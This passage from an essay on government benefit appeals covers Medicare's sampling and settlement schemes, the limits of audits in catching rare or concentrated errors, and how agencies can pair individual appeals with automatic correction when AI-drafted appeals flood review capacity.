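When one party brings many similar appeals, a judge can decide a random sample of them and extrapolate the result to the rest. Medicare's hearings office began testing this in July 2014 with healthcare providers that had at least 250 disputed claims. GAO reports that only one provider had volunteered by August 2015. That provider's 405 appeals amounted to about 40 per cent of one judge's yearly workload.

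A flat offer attracted far more interest. Medicare offered to pay hospitals 68 per cent of the amount at stake in disputes about certain inpatient stays if they dropped their appeals. The offer settled 243,389 of the 786,507 appeals waiting for a hearing. A hospital could not settle only its weak claims and keep appealing the strong ones. But the offer paid the same percentage for weak and strong claims, so hospitals with the weakest cases gained most.

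Averaging can be fair to a hospital because the hospital makes up on some claims what it loses on others. Averaging doesn't work for 300 people with one claim each. If 15 per cent of them were wrongly refused, giving everyone 15 per cent of the rent supplement would underpay 45 people and overpay 255.

### What checks on the whole system miss

An audit examines only the cases in its sample. The pensioner whose file contains another woman's bank accounts needs someone to look at her file, because an accurate estimate of the error rate won't correct it. The motor finance scheme therefore lets customers ask the ombudsman to review a lender's decision, but customers who accept an early settlement offer can't take it to the ombudsman.

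Sampling can also miss errors that are rare or concentrated in a small group. If a fault affects 20 of the agency's 10,000 refusals, there is about one chance in three that a sample of 544 contains none of them. If 400 of the refusals concern people without payslips, the sample will include only about 22 of them, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points for that group. The auditor can draw more files from small groups, but first has to know which groups to check. A single well-documented appeal can reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for.

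An agency may also capture the audit by influencing what counts as an error. If auditors count only refusals that no reasonable official could have made as errors, the reported error rate may fall from 15 per cent to 3 per cent without any improvement in the decisions. Individual appeals provide a check on this. In an ordinary year, reviewers overturn 500 of the 10,000 refusals, which is already 5 per cent, so an audit that reported 3 per cent would have to be wrong or use a different standard.

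### Combining appeals with automatic correction

In the earlier example, AI drafting brings in 8,000 appeals, but the agency can review only 3,000. The agency could guarantee a prompt human review to anyone who faces grave harm, such as eviction. It should confirm the danger with the court or the landlord, because brokers would soon add a paragraph about eviction to every template. If 1,000 appeals met this test, the agency could use 544 of the remaining 2,000 reviews for the audit and 1,456 for other appeals.

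In this year flooded with appeals, the audit doesn't reduce the number of errors the agency corrects. Fifteen per cent of both appealed and randomly selected refusals are wrong, so 3,000 reviews correct about 450 errors however the agency divides them between appeals and the audit. If the audit uncovers the payslip fault early in the year, the agency can rerun all the affected cases and correct 900 errors at once. The errors that reviewers find in other cases bring the total to about 1,100.

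Automatic correction also prevents repeated appeals about the same issue. GAO describes how a refused claim for one month's rental of oxygen equipment led Medicare to refuse the later months as well. One patient's supply could therefore produce twelve appeals in a year, and winning the first generally did not settle the rest. An agency could require its staff to look for matching cases when a reviewer finds a fault that is likely to recur.

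The correction should be automatic only when it benefits the person concerned. Robodebt was an attempt to correct many past payments at once. If a repaired program indicates that someone received too much, the agency should show her the calculation and hear her answer before it demands any money.

Someone also has to check that the correction was made. Pi and colleagues found that people who contest AI systems often win only partial or reversible changes, and advise them to keep pressing the institution while it carries out its promises. An auditor can test a repair with a small new sample. If the payslip fault still caused 9 per cent of refusals, a sample of 200 new ones would include about 18 such cases, so finding none would be strong evidence that the repair had worked.
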